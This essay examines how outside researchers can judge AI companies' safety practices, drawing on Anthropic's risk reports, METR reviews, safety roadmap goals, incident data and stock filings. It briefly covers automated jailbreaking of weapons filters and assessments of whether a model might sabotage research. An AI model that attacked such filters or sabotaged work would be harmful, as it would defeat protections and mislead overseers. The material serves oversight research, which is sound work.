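Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. To use that change in a risk model, a researcher would need to know what probabilities the words stand for. The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but rud.is reports that Anthropic was less confident in it. The company's models now score too close to the maximum on its best tests for those tests to measure further progress.

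### What outside reviewers found

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments and was most critical of the February report. In that report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, based partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey had too few participants and that its answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and it had not considered that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

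METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it, as did the lack of any public report of the model automating a major field. Researchers should therefore record separately whether a company's conclusion is right and whether its published evidence supports it.

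METR published a review of the original text and another of the version it expected Anthropic to release after corrections. A researcher can compare the two to see what outside review changed.

The reviewers had much better access than the public. For an assessment of whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It also saw a draft internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). In an earlier pilot, METR (2025) also interviewed key employees and concluded that the redactions were justified on balance. But in all these reviews METR was responding to a case that Anthropic had built, whereas a full independent assessment would start from the reviewers' own questions.

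Most Risk Reports don't have to undergo outside review. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review, but *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the Trust did not request one for the August report. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons anyway.

A review is required when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. In November Anthropic said the company had crossed this threshold but its newest model had not, so it's unclear whether the requirement now applies. The next report is due by mid-February 2027. Anthropic could resolve the uncertainty by commissioning a full review whether or not one is required.

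### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

The Roadmap lists safety goals with target dates. Anthropic shares the full version with all full-time employees and publishes a redacted version and a log of every change (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the original wording of each former goal, so the company can't quietly make a goal easier and then claim to have met it.

For one of those goals, Anthropic promised in February 2026 to build a method that would find jailbreaks of its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and had "moderate confidence" of succeeding. It marked the goal complete on 6 October.

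Anthropic compared its automated system with bounty submissions made between April and September. The comparison covered eight forbidden questions and three generations of filters, or 24 pairs. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounty hunters took weeks or months.

Outsiders can check that Anthropic set the goal in advance and reported success before the deadline, but they can't yet check the result itself because the company has published only a summary and has promised a fuller account. The comparison is also narrower than the goal, since beating the best submission on eight questions doesn't show that the system finds as many different kinds of jailbreak as hundreds of people do. An embedded evaluator could rescore the 24 pairs and examine how varied the attacks are.

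The result measures how good the attacker is, but gives little evidence of whether the filters have improved. Anthropic could help show whether they have by publishing how long the same system took to break each of the three generations of filters. If it took two hours to break the oldest and twenty to break the newest, the filters have probably become stronger.

The other former goals are harder to judge. Of the five in the archive, Anthropic marks four as complete and one as retired. One of the four is a security project whose first phase Anthropic postponed from May to September to free resources for other security work. Anthropic says it "broadly achieved" the substance of the project but acknowledges that it did not focus on the physical security controls in the original description. The retired goal concerned alignment. Anthropic had tested its arguments for the models' safety less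 extensively than it intended, and it had stopped routine checks of training data because they found nothing new. An outside grader might have judged both the security and alignment goals partly met.

The log also contains a clue about whether public goals matter. In May Anthropic decided not to set a new goal on data retention because it expected other internal processes to push the work forward. A researcher could compare projects that had a public deadline with similar ones that did not. If both finish on time equally often, public deadlines probably add little.

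### Incidents and whistleblowers

Companies publish some data on misuse. In 2026 Anthropic released a 154-page report with case studies of scientists using its models for possible weapons research, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that outside experts read it before publication, but that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company didn't know whether research at a military institution was meant for weapons. Case studies show that misuse occurs, but to estimate how often, researchers would also need to know how many accounts the company examined and how it chose the cases.

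There is no common definition of an incident. The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, and a count based on it would include news about risk, such as *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an entry about the publication of the August Risk Report. California's legal definition may exclude even the attack on Hugging Face, so a count based on it might be close to zero every year.

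Companies send regulators in California and the EU reports that the public does not see. GovAI thinks the content of these reports broadly resembles that of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Officials could use the unpublished reports to compare companies, which outsiders can't do because other developers publish no equivalent to Anthropic's. From 2027 California must publish a yearly summary of incidents, but it will be anonymised and aggregated, so researchers won't be able to match an incident to a company's policy.

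Whistleblowers can reveal what a company would rather hide. Those who come forward may be unusually alarmed or unhappy, so researchers would need to check their accounts against documents. Whistleblowers are also too few to show how common violations are.

Anthropic holds better data on this. It must investigate and document every staff report of a possible breach of its policy, and update its board on such reports each quarter. It does not have to tell the public about a breach, even a confirmed one that affects safety. Publishing the yearly number of reports and confirmed breaches would take little effort. A rise could mean either more breaches or more trust in the reporting channel, so an outside reviewer should also read a sample of the reports.

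Without such data, the public depends on what the company chooses to admit. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some other tests without basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. It judged that every lapse posed minimal risk. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between tests that year, so the same delay would no longer break the rule.

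### Stock-market filings

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 gave researchers a source of information with stronger legal penalties for false statements. Under American securities law, investors can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the documents for a new share issue, and they generally don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Anthropic must now also file regular reports, but investors who sue over those usually have to show that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about it.

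The filings are most useful when they contain specific facts, such as Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model. A researcher can compare these facts with the company's policy and see whether the company told investors and the public the same thing.

Securities law protects investors, however, so a company has to disclose only what matters to them. It might leave out a faulty safeguard that doesn't threaten its revenue. The filings of Google's parent company and Meta will probably contain less about AI safety, because both have large advertising businesses, which make a problem with one model matter less to their investors.

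### What embedded evaluators can see

The METR staff inside Anthropic are best placed to find out whether the company's policy caused a decision. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, employees are encouraged to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. The METR staff can publish on the level of risk, incidents and the company's practices, so they should be able to publish a history of how the filters came about.

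METR's reviewers can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic may require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted text. These are good terms, but Anthropic did not offer them from the start. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

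Other evaluators, including those at OpenAI, get less access. Anthropic is creating three access tiers, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish.

The small number of people is another limit. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. He is right about a full audit, but six people could reconstruct one decision if they had the time and the old records.

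METR has also shown that one evaluator can study several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers of a company's own report rarely get such an assurance from someone who has seen the redacted text.

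### Five improvements and what they would cost

Zhu wants each revision to come with a list of material changes, which would take little time to write. At 15 minutes per change, describing all 86 changes in Anthropic's February revision would take less than three working days. The bad publicity would hurt the company more than the loss of staff time.

Before a safeguard takes effect, the company should publish how it will judge success, so that it cannot pick flattering results afterwards. For the weapons filters, it could report how long a fixed team takes to break them, how many harmless requests they block, and what share of all traffic they cover. Measuring coverage would probably have exposed the gap on the contractor platforms much earlier. The company could add better measures later, as long as it kept reporting the original ones.

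A company should also record when its policy changes a decision. When the policy leads staff to delay a release or reject an exemption, they would write down what they would otherwise have done and who disagreed. Staff might exaggerate the policy's influence, but a note written at the time would be more reliable than a memory two years later.

Researchers need a shared safeguard test, in which the same outside team attacks every company's old and new models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, examined companies' biological risk tests and found that only benchmarks, which are sets of questions with fixed answers, allow easy numerical comparison across companies and over time. Those benchmarks measure what a model knows, not how well its safeguards work.

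If ten testers each spent two weeks on each of four companies twice a year, they would do 160 weeks of work, or about three and a half full-time jobs. At $300,000 per job, this would cost roughly $1 million a year, plus computing and management. The testers would have to keep some questions secret so that companies couldn't train for them. They would also have to report dangerous jailbreaks privately.

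AI companies could give researchers secure access to old budgets, messages and test results. Statistical agencies already let approved researchers analyse confidential tax and health records in controlled rooms, and check the results before releasing them. Doing the same at AI companies would require vetting, secure equipment and staff to find the records. An outside body should choose the projects, because companies would otherwise favour researchers they expected to be friendly.

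**Evaluators should have independent funding.** METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months in 2026, so a well-known evaluator can attract large sums without charging the companies it assesses. Smaller groups may find that harder. A levy on developers, distributed by a public body, would give them steady income that no single company could withdraw. The levy would also give officials influence over which questions get studied, so researchers should be able to appeal or find other funding.

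### Security, trade secrets and lawsuits

Companies have good reasons to keep some information private. A detailed description of a filter could help an attacker get around it, and an evaluator might be easier to steal from than a developer. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later systematically probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but the two incidents support the companies' concern. The best solution is to keep the data on the company's own hardware and have researchers work with it there, as Anthropic does with METR.

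Trade secrets are harder to deal with because the same fact can matter to both rivals and safety researchers. Knowing how much AI speeds up a company's research, for example, would help researchers assess risk, but it would also help rivals compete. An evaluator could see the exact figure and publish only whether it supports the company's conclusion. Anthropic's policy already requires outside reviewers to say whether a redaction matters to any disagreement they have with the report. Delaying disclosure also helps. A study of the weapons filters needs records mostly from 2024 and 2025, many of which will have lost their commercial value.

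Lawyers may also worry that a candid record of decisions will end up in court. A partial solution is to follow the example of US aviation, where pilots can report safety problems confidentially to a system run by NASA and receive limited protection from penalties. Lawmakers could similarly protect AI companies' decision records, while leaving other evidence available to people who have been harmed. The protection should not cover concealment or deliberate violations, since companies could otherwise hide misconduct by recording it in the protected file.
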